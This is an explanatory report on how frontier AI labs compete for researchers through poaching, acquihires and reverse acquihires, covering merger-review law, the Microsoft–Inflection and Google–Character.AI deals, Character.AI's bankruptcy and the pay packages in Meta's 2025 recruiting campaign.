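# Competition for researchers among frontier AI labs: poaching, acquihires and pay

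## Why a few researchers are worth so much, and the ways to hire them

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for staff as well as for customers and computer chips. A few hundred people have the experience to build the most capable models, and since 2024 the labs have pursued them with very large pay packages, individual recruiting (called poaching when the person works for a competitor) and deals that move a whole team at once. This matters to people outside the industry because the ability to build advanced AI may end up in even fewer firms, and because firms may come to treat risk more or less seriously as the people who worry about it change jobs.

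### Why the skill is scarce

Much of what a frontier researcher knows comes from work on very large training runs. In a training run, a model learns from data over weeks or months, and a full-size run uses many thousands of specialised chips. Some problems appear only at that scale. For example, a run may become unstable after a month, or a mixture of data that helped a small model may not help a large one. Researchers can't practise on such problems without the chips, which few employers have. Universities mostly lack them, and their graduates have increasingly gone to industry, where the chips are. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, Fridman's 2026 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, cites a count in which 21% of AI PhDs went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Meta has reportedly made computing power part of its offers by promising recruits a fixed allotment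 of chips for their own research.

These researchers are also scarce because much of what they know is unpublished or unwritten. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the training method. Even inside a lab, the record of what failed and why is largely in the memory of the people who were there. Hiring one of them is a quick way to avoid repeating those failures.

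A rough calculation shows why a lab might pay a great deal for a researcher who makes a wasted training run less likely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and in 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of models then in training at about $1 billion. Spending on computing has grown since, so $1 billion is a conservative estimate for a leading lab's largest run today. Fridman cites a New York Times report from July 2025 that researchers were negotiating packages of $250 million. Spread over four years, that is $62.5 million a year, or about 6% of the cost of one such run. A lab that makes one run a year would recover the money if the researcher cut the chance of wasting it by a little over six percentage points.

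Training runs seldom fail completely, because engineers save copies of the partly trained model and restart from them. A more common loss is a finished model that is worse than a competitor's, which can cost more than the computing did. The calculation gives only the most a lab should be willing to pay for a researcher. The actual price depends on who else is bidding and how the lab hires.

### Recruiting one person, buying the company, or hiring the team without it

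The simplest way to hire researchers is to recruit them one at a time. The recruit receives a salary, often a signing bonus, and shares that vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. The new employer may also compensate the recruit for unvested shares lost by leaving. The old employer and its investors receive nothing. Colleagues who stay keep their jobs and shares, and some get a raise to discourage them from following. Nobody has to report the hire to a competition authority.

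In an acquihire, a firm buys a company mainly to employ its staff. The price goes to the shareholders, so investors, founders and employees with vested shares all have a claim to part of it, including employees the buyer doesn't want. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) gives the example of Drop.io, a popular file-sharing startup that Facebook bought in 2010. Facebook closed the service at once and gave the startup's chief executive a new job. US reporting rules treat an acquihire like any other purchase of a company, whatever the buyer's motive, but many acquihires are too small to report. Of the unreported acquisitions that five large technology companies made between 2010 and 2019, about 65% cost less than $25 million and more than half involved a target with fewer than ten employees, according to government data cited in the paper.

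In a reverse acquihire, a larger firm hires a startup's founders and key staff without buying the company. It also pays the startup for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, which leaves the startup free to license it to others. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024 and Google with Character.AI that August. Much of the fee typically passes through the startup to its investors, whose returns vary. When Amazon hired the founders and nearly two-thirds of the staff of Adept in June 2024, Adept's investors got back only what they had put in.

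Employees who aren't hired away usually fare worst. They still have jobs, but at a company without its leaders, and Fridman reports that their shares often end up worthless. In a sale, shareholders would have had a claim on the price and might have had a vote. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Two former stockholders have since sued Groq's directors, alleging that they handed over its technology and engineers for about $20 billion without a stockholder vote, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. Groq still operates, so a reverse acquihire doesn't always leave the company without a working business.

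### What the parties must report

The US Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires the parties to a large purchase of shares or assets to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) before the deal closes, then wait, usually for 30 days. Congress passed it because separating two businesses after a merger is much harder than stopping the merger. If the reviewing agency asks for more documents, the wait generally runs until 30 days after the parties have supplied them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Since February 2026 the parties must report every such deal worth more than $535.5 million. According to Mondaq, they must report deals worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million only if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other of at least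 $26.8 million. An FTC rule also forbids structuring a deal to avoid filing, and lets the agencies judge a deal by its substance rather than its form. They have seldom used the rule. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $5 million over a sale in which, according to Fridman, Toshiba sold all the voting shares in a subsidiary for $900 and sold Canon a single non-voting share for $6 billion.

Companies have completed reverse acquihires without a filing because, according to American Action Forum, a firm has to report a deal only when it buys voting securities or assets. Hiring people is neither, and the companies have treated a non-exclusive licence the same way. Fridman argues that they're wrong because the hiring firm is really buying the startup's know-how and business information, which are assets even when employees carry them in their heads. One objection is that a startup doesn't own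 its employees, who were already free to take their skills elsewhere. But then it's hard to explain why the hiring firm pays the startup hundreds of millions of dollars. There is very little case law either way.

US officials have moved towards Fridman's position in 2026 but have not yet made new law. In March the FTC and DOJ described a rise in unreported deals that in practice removed a competitor, and asked whether the filing rules should change (*Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*, 2026). A day later the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). The FTC aimed to propose new rules by the end of 2026, but a public comment period of 60 days or more would normally follow (DLA Piper, 2026).

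The technology industry association CCIA (2026) objects that the agencies should first show which problems their existing powers can't reach. That's a fair demand, since the agencies can already investigate and challenge deals that nobody had to report, as WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) notes. But they don't get the chance to review those deals before the team has moved. The Groq deal is a test of the existing powers. The DOJ is examining whether Nvidia structured it to avoid review, according to Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026). A fine is possible but an order to undo the deal is unlikely, according to 许's *规避反垄断审查*, a Chinese-language article relaying The New York Times.

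### What an employer can do to stop people leaving

A noncompete clause is a promise by an employee not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. In California, where most of the US frontier labs are based, section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code makes such clauses void, and since 2024 employers may not try to enforce one that an employee signed in another state. So a researcher can leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic the following Monday. The law makes an exception for owners who sell a business, so the buyer in an ordinary acquihire can sometimes hold the founders to a noncompete, which a lab that hires them directly can't do.

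English courts, by contrast, will enforce a noncompete if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, based in London, held some UK staff to noncompetes of up to a year and paid some of them during that time. AI changes so fast that knowledge of a lab's current methods loses much of its value within a year.

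Employers might instead agree not to recruit each other's staff. In the US, a bare no-poach agreement is illegal under the Sherman Act of 1890, the basic law against agreements that restrain trade, and since 2016 the DOJ has said it may prosecute one as a crime. In 2010, Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar settled with the DOJ over promises not to cold-call one another's employees, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a class action by the workers.

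That leaves trade-secret law, which protects confidential information such as source code but not the general skill a person builds up at work. The two are hard to separate when a researcher's value lies in knowing what works. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away xAI's engineers to get at its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that, as she wrote, the complaint pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. A former employee's possession of confidential files was not enough. According to Mondaq, xAI had to make a plausible case that OpenAI itself, and not just one of its hires, had misappropriated the secrets.

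The second complaint centered on a presentation that one xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that complaint too on June 15, 2026, this time permanently. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a court can't infer from such questions that they wanted secrets. OpenAI says Li never worked there. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

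OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees, days after Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. xAI has appealed, and the appeal appears to be still pending. In its opening brief of August 24, xAI argues that Lin set "an impossibly high bar" for such claims, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). Unless xAI wins, a Californian lab that wants to keep its researchers will have to rely mainly on pay, unvested shares and interesting work.

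### When bidding for staff does harm

Free movement and high pay are often good for workers, but economists have described two ways that hiring a team can do harm.

Benkert and colleagues model talent hoarding, which is hiring people partly to keep them from a competitor, even where they would be more productive elsewhere. Two equal firms compete in one market while a startup works in an unrelated one, so neither firm has a reason to buy it just to remove a competitor. Each firm is either a high or a low match for the startup's team, and only that firm knows which. The startup and its buyer earn more together than apart if the match is high, and less if it is low. Either kind of purchase can hurt the other firm, but a high-match one hurts it more. One firm has the chance to bid before the other.

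A high-match first firm always buys. A low-match first firm buys when λ, the probability that the other firm is a high match, is large enough:

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\pi + \Pi - \bar{\Pi}_L}{\Pi - \underline{\Pi}_H}$$

Here π is the startup's own profit, which is also its price; Π is each firm's profit if nobody buys; $\bar{\Pi}_L$ is a low-match buyer's profit before it pays the price; and $\underline{\Pi}_H$ is a firm's profit after a high-match competitor has bought. The numerator is what the buyer loses on the deal taken by itself, and the denominator is what it would lose if a high-match competitor got the team.

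Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team is worth 10 to firm A and 14 to firm B, and that A would lose 6 if B got it. In an open auction, A will bid up to 16, the 10 it gains plus the 6 it avoids losing. B will bid up to 14 plus whatever it would lose if A won. If that loss is under 2, A gets the team, although B would use it better. Now suppose that A can bid first, as in the model, and that the startup earns 12 on its own. A must pay 12 for a team worth 10 to it, a net cost of 2, but avoids a loss of 6 if B is a high match. A therefore buys if it thinks the chance of that is at least one in three.

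The damage would be smaller with a patent, because A could buy it and license it to B at a profit to both. A doesn't own its researchers, so it can't license them to B.

It is less clear how well this fits frontier labs, and Benkert and colleagues' paper is theoretical and doesn't measure hoarding at any AI company. They find hoarding most likely where there are few competitors, especially where a dominant firm faces a challenger, which seems to describe AI. But they also find it less common when both firms bid at once and when the startup can bargain hard, and a famous researcher with several offers is in that position. They don't recommend a general ban. When some acquihires help consumers and others hurt them, a ban leaves consumers better off on average only if high matches are neither very rare nor very common. FTC commissioner Mark Meador has been less cautious, calling the practice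 "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor" in a speech quoted by WilmerHale.

The second model concerns monopsony power, an employer's power to hold down pay because workers have few other employers to go to. Benkert and colleagues summarise the argument, made by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke. A firm that recruits a startup's engineers one by one must beat what the startup would pay to keep them. If it buys the startup instead, it removes that competing offer and can pay the same engineers less, which can make the purchase more profitable than direct hiring. Fridman extends the argument to reverse acquihires, which also weaken an independent employer and leave everyone else in the field with fewer alternatives. The argument is strongest where the startup was the engineers' best alternative, and much weaker for a researcher whom several frontier labs want. The pay packages offered in 2025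 hardly suggest that employers had more bargaining power than the top researchers.

The opposing view is that most of this is ordinary competition for labour. Bidding raises pay and draws people to wherever they produce the most, which for an AI researcher may well be the firm with the most chips. Fridman, who wants more review of these deals, accepts that they can raise salaries and give able people the resources to build better products. Even in the hoarding model, it is efficient for a firm to hire a team that matches it well. But in that model the highest bidder isn't always the best user of the team, because part of the bid may reflect fear of a stronger competitor. One relevant but inconclusive finding is that employees who arrive through an acquihire leave at a higher rate than regular hires at the same kind of firm. Benkert and colleagues read this as consistent with hoarding, but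 they note that people who join startups may simply prefer working in them.

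## Two teams hired without buying the company: Inflection and Character.AI

In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees without buying the company, a two-year-old AI startup. Five months later Google hired the founders of Character.AI and a smaller share of its staff in a similar deal. Competition authorities have since disagreed about whether they can review such deals as mergers.

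### How Microsoft hired Inflection's team

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan, a leading researcher there, started Inflection in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman. Its product was Pi, a chatbot meant to be a kind and emotionally intelligent companion. According to Fridman, Inflection raised over $1.5 billion from backers including Microsoft and Nvidia, who valued it at more than $4 billion about a year after its founding. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan as its chief scientist.

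The most detailed public account of the deal is a 2024 decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. The CMA removed the sums from the published version, but Fridman gives the two main ones from press reports. Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology as it stood that day, and another $30 million for a waiver in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how the startup could use it. Under a transition services agreement, Microsoft lent Inflection some of the engineers it had just hired, to provide technical support.

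Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection would have brought it no real benefit. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and didn't want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark.

Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned to selling its models to businesses. In August 2024 it capped the number of messages free users could send to Pi to save computing power. It also let them export their conversations. In November, White told TechCrunch that Inflection was no longer competing to build next-generation models.

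### Whether a team can be an "enterprise"

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a relevant merger situation. One condition is that two enterprises cease to be distinct. UK law defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities, whatever legal entity carries them on. "Bare assets" don't count as an enterprise. A firm acquires bare assets if it gets no more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring people separately on the market. The UK Supreme Court made this distinction in 2015 in a case about SeaFrance, a failed ferry company whose ships Eurotunnel had bought.

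Microsoft argued that it had only recruited a competitor's staff, which was normal in a free labour market, and that Inflection had not transferred a business to it. It said that employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some people stayed or went elsewhere. It said the licence only let the new recruits use what they knew without being sued. It added that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone, while its former staff worked only on Microsoft's projects.

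The CMA replied that it looks at the substance of a deal, not its legal form. AI products go out of date quickly unless a capable team keeps developing them, so the team is the core of the business. Acquiring almost all of that team, with its shared know-how, could by itself count as acquiring an enterprise, and the licence strengthened that conclusion. The CMA also found that the team had continued at least Inflection's consumer work inside Microsoft. Hiring the same number of engineers from different employers wouldn't have given Microsoft a group with established projects and ways of working, ready to start at once.

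This is a persuasive answer to the bare-assets argument, and the transition services agreement supports it because Inflection needed help from people who had just left. But outsiders can't fully check the finding that the old work continued, because the CMA blacked out most of the internal documents it relied on. The decision also doesn't set a minimum number of people who must move. In this case the "vast majority" did, and it's unclear how the CMA would treat a lab that hired a third of a competitor's researchers.

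The deal also had to meet the CMA's share-of-supply test, which requires the merging businesses to have a combined share of at least 25% of the supply of some product in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. Measured by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the combined share was above 25%, of which Inflection contributed between zero and five percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI let it influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot at the time, the test would have been much harder to meet.

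The CMA found that it could review the deal, and cleared it in September 2024. Pi had few UK users and had not sustained its user growth. Competitors didn't see its emotional intelligence as a threat, and they could easily have copied its features if customers had started to value them. Inflection's plans for business customers were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had looked at its model named a feature that made it more attractive than established models. The CMA therefore saw no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition.

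The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but never assessed its effects on competition. Seven EU countries that couldn't review the deal under their own laws had asked the Commission to do it. On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina that the Commission can't accept such requests. The Commission said on September 18 that the countries had withdrawn their requests because of that ruling. In November, Germany's Federal Cartel Office also decided that hiring the team and licensing the technology amounted to a merger, but that it had no power to review it because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

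The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review. The agency doesn't appear to have announced a result. In Europe, three authorities agreed that hiring a team this way can be a merger, but only the British one could examine the consequences.

### Google, Character.AI and Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, and Shazeer left in 2021, frustrated that the company wouldn't release it. The two founded Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. In August 2024 both men returned to Google with some of their researchers. Google took a non-exclusive licence to the startup's language-model technology, and the startup's general counsel became interim chief executive,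 according to Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO*. According to press reports, about 30 of some 130 employees moved, and Google paid $2.7 billion.

Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. In June 2026, news broke that he was leaving for OpenAI. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls the deal a total failure, since hiring Shazeer was the main reason for it and Google got less than two years of his work. That may be too harsh, because that much work on Gemini could be worth a great deal to a company of Google's size. But a large payment to a startup doesn't guarantee that its founder will stay at the new employer. By taking a licence instead of buying the company, Google may also have given up the chance to hold Shazeer to a noncompete.

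Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the DOJ was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid a merger review. No outcome of that inquiry appears to be public either.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Siegler argues that Google "gutted" the company by taking Shazeer and several of his best people. In its court filings, however, the company mainly blamed costs. In one application, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it attributed its lack of cash to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

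Bot Mutiny also reports figures that the news site 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. In 2024 Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing. Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, less than 40% of that bill. By the first eight months of 2026 it had cut computing to about $7 million a month, but it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Koebler (2026) writes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the filings describe a business that couldn't have lasted even without its legal problems.

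Families also sued Character.AI over teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits, including ones over two suicides, according to Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants alongside the company. At least one of the teenagers, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024, before the Google deal. Siegler accepts that the deal probably didn't cause such harms, but thinks losing the founders made them harder to address.

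The deal could still have contributed to the bankruptcy indirectly. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have also spent far more than they earned, and have survived by raising new money. A company whose famous founders have left will find that harder. Adams wrote that many employees quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability", although the published extracts don't show when. But losing the research team also removed a large expense, because Character.AI stopped developing its own foundation models and adapted freely available ones instead, which Adams listed among its savings. On this evidence, the deal weakened a company that was already losing money quickly, but probably wasn't the main reason it failed.

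Character.AI then lost a second group of leaders. In September 2026 Disney hired its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as chief technology officer, and Siegler reports that many of the technical staff went with him. The court's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) mentions a transition services agreement between Disney and Character.AI dated September 18, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing. Disney then agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Together, the hires and the licence resemble a small reverse acquihire completed through a bankruptcy court.

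A separate buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the chatbot platform at auction with a bid worth over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales need the court's approval, and a hearing is due on December 7 and 8, 2026. Together they would bring in about 2% of what Google paid in 2024.

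### What the payments were for

Most of the money Microsoft and Google paid went to the startups' shareholders, so the average per recruit doesn't show what each person received. That average is about $9 million for Microsoft ($650 million for 70 employees) and about $84 million for Google ($2.7 billion for 32 people, counting the founders). Inflection's investors reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in, and Google's payment reportedly bought out Character.AI's shareholders at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Shazeer received hundreds of millions of dollars because he owned a large part of Character.AI, while an engineer with few shares would have received far less. The totals also leave out the salaries and stock that Microsoft and Google gave their recruits.

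Fridman argues that these deals are asset acquisitions. She cites how the agencies treat intangible assets when they order merging companies to sell something off, how they review intellectual property licences, and guidance from foreign authorities. She suggests that regulators consider how much money changed hands, how many staff moved, and whether the larger firm took over the startup's earlier work. Inflection meets all three criteria. Character.AI is a harder case because, although the payment was four times as large, only about a quarter of the staff left and the chatbot stayed with the startup.

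Those who see the deals as ordinary competition for labour can object that a reporting rule might make engineers wait a month or more to start a job nobody disputes they may take. Fridman replies that competition for workers alone wouldn't explain the size of the payments to the startups. The firms say they are paying for a licence, but she argues that such a licence would normally cost much less.

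Her benchmark for a normal price is weak because it comes from data licences. These give a company text or images to train on, while Microsoft and Google licensed finished models and the technology behind them. There's little reason to expect the two kinds of licence to cost the same.

The Disney agreement is a closer comparison because it is also a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. Disney paid less than 1% of Google's price, but it was dealing with a bankrupt seller, and the technology Google had licensed was two years newer and probably worth more. Even if Google's licence was worth ten times as much as Disney's, it would account for only about 7% of the $2.7 billion. That supports Fridman's view that Google was paying mostly for something else, but it doesn't settle whether that something else was a business asset in the legal sense. Part of the money may have bought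 the consent of investors who could otherwise have sued, as Microsoft openly did with its $30 million waiver.

### Did the deals concentrate the market?

After the deals, neither Inflection nor Character.AI tried to build frontier models. Other large firms made similar agreements. Amazon hired the founders of the robotics startup Covariant in August 2024. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding startup Windsurf and hire its chief executive. If every promising team ends up at one of the companies with the most computing power, fewer independent developers will be left to compete with them.

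Still, it's hard to show that customers lost much from these two deals. The CMA found that Inflection put little pressure on its competitors and would have struggled to catch up, and Character.AI's accounts suggest that it couldn't have afforded to train frontier models for long. Hiring a startup's team removes little competition if the startup was about to stop competing anyway. The Inflection deal may even have added a competitor. Microsoft had relied mainly on OpenAI's models, and in August 2025 Suleyman's division released MAI-1-preview, the first large model it had trained from start to finish itself. The CMA couldn't count this as a gain because it treated Microsoft and OpenAI as a single business.

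The deals may do more harm to future startups. Fridman argues that employees and investors will hesitate to join or fund a company if its founders can leave with a few chosen employees. This seems right for employees, who can lose most of the value of their shares, but it is less convincing for investors. Those who bought into Character.AI at a $1 billion valuation in 2023 reportedly sold at about two and a half times that price the next year, which is a good reason to back another startup like it. Researchers also don't always stay with the firm that paid for their team. Shazeer, one of Google's best-known researchers, left for a competitor, though he went to another of the largest labs and not to a new company.

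The deal between Nvidia and Groq, which the DOJ is investigating, could affect competition much more. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Groq competed with it directly. Axios reported that about 90% of Groq's staff were expected to move. Reported values for the deal include $17 billion and $20 billion, both far above the HSR Act's reporting thresholds, so the dispute is about whether a licence and a mass hiring count as an acquisition. If the DOJ decides they do in this case, a fine alone would do little to discourage similar deals. The maximum penalty for failing to report is about $53,000 a day, or roughly $19 million for a full year, which is about 0.1% of the lower estimate of what Nvidia paid.

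## Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign and what it bought

In 2025 Meta tried to assemble a new team from its competitors' best researchers, bidding for most of them individually, whereas Microsoft and Google had each hired existing teams in 2024.

### Why Meta started bidding

For two years, Meta's Llama models had been among the best that anyone could download. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Critics accused Meta of publishing misleading test scores for it, and the company kept delaying the largest version, Behemoth. Meta also had no reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese lab DeepSeek all did. Several people had also left Meta, including Boris Cherny, an engineer who went to Anthropic and created its coding tool, Claude Code (Fortune, 2025).

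Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first tried to buy whole companies. Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, turned him down, and so did the AI search company Perplexity, according to Fortune (2025).

He then turned to Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. On June 12, 2025, Scale announced an investment from Meta, which Scale's lawyers put at $14.35 billion (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). Meta got 49% of the company. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, joined Meta but stayed on Scale's board. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow him, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

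Fridman counts this as a reverse acquihire. Unlike Microsoft and Google, Meta bought shares, but they carry no votes, so the purchase didn't require a filing under the HSR Act. Scale passed the money on to its shareholders, and one early investor, Accel, expected to receive $2.5 billion. Scale sold data to Meta's competitors, who now had reason to worry about what Meta might learn from Scale. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to stop buying. In July Scale laid off about 200 people.

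Meta's $14.35 billion also bought almost half of a working business and a larger supply of data, so only part of it was the price of hiring Wang. But Meta probably wouldn't have paid that much for a non-voting stake if Wang had stayed where he was.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

On June 30 Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was putting all of Meta's work on large models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Wang would lead it with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. The memo, which Fortune printed in full, named eleven other recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice-AI startup. Meta had also just hired three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office who weren't on the list. In July it added Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's foundation models, and several of his colleagues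 followed.

In late July, Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, one of the seven from OpenAI, chief scientist of the division (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). In August, Meta split MSL into four groups. The most important was TBD Lab, which builds the largest models and, according to The Decoder, works almost entirely apart from the rest of the company. Meta also paused hiring that month, after reportedly hiring more than 50 AI researchers and engineers. In October, it cut about 600 jobs in the division, but none in TBD Lab.

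### What Meta offered

In June 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses and even more in yearly pay, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. The last claim soon looked doubtful, because Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI in two weeks, according to *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), a Chinese-language survey of the market.

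People at Meta disputed the reported bonuses. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth told employees that the company was filling "a small number of leadership roles" and that those people "do command a premium". Lucas Beyer, one of the three from Zurich, wrote that they had not received $100 million signing bonuses and called the story fake news.

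These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone could make $100 million in a first year, mostly in shares, without receiving a signing bonus, which is cash paid for joining. Later press reports describe roughly that. Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year for some people. Bloomberg put Pang's at over $200 million. The $250 million package in the New York Times article that Fridman cites was for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had reportedly turned down about half as much. The largest figure was for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. He declined that summer, then joined Meta in the autumn.

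Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the $300 million reports false and said that others had misrepresented the company's pay "all over the place". He also rejected the account of Tulloch's offer. Meta clearly paid a few people far more than the usual rate, since Bosworth said so and several news organisations reported sums above $100 million. But none of the figures comes from a published contract, so the exact amounts remain uncertain. The $1.5 billion figure is the least certain because it reportedly assumed top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price.

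### How such a package pays out

Shares are by far the largest part of these packages. The company fixes their number at the start, so their value changes with the share price. Most vest over time, but some may also depend on results. Pang's package, for example, depended on specific milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*.

The table shows an invented package of $200 million over four years, assuming a constant share price. The time-based shares vest in equal amounts every three months, the milestone shares can vest only from the second year on, and the recruit must repay the signing bonus if they leave within twelve months.

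| Part of the package | Total over four years | Received after one year | Given up by leaving then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Signing bonus | $16 million | $16 million | nothing |
| Shares that vest with time | $120 million | $30 million | $90 million |
| Shares that depend on milestones | $60 million | nothing | $60 million |
| Total | $200 million | $47 million | $153 million |

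After a year, the recruit has received less than a quarter of the headline sum. To hire them, a competitor must replace up to $150 million in shares, though the milestone shares are worth less than their full value because the recruit might miss the targets. A recruit who leaves after seven months returns the bonus and keeps about $15.6 million, made up of two instalments of shares and some salary.

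When the shares vest matters as much as the total. Fortune (2025) reported that the share grants in Meta's offers often vested immediately. If half of the time-based shares in the example vested on the first day, the recruit would have $92 million after a year and would give up $108 million by leaving. Early vesting makes an offer more attractive, especially to someone who must give up unvested shares to join, but it gives the recruit less reason to stay.

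### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

In a message to staff, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the departures to a home break-in. OpenAI responded by promising to "fight to keep every one of you" and said it was "recalibrating" pay, according to coverage linked in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

OpenAI then gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' shares vest sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Startups commonly make new employees wait a year before any shares vest, a rule known as a vesting cliff. OpenAI had already cut the wait to six months in April 2025, and it dropped the rule in December. The change makes joining less risky, and it also lets someone who leaves after three months keep vested shares.

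钟 reports that OpenAI's share-based pay reached an average of about $1.5 million per employee. With roughly 4,000 employees at the time, the total was about $6 billion a year, enough to fund 80 four-year packages of $300 million each. OpenAI was also spending heavily, but across its whole staff.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match competitors' offers to individual employees, even if that meant losing them, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). He argues that matching would be unfair to equally able colleagues who happened not to get an offer, and would damage the company's culture. The policy is easier to keep when employees own shares that are rising fast in value, as Anthropic's employees did in those years.

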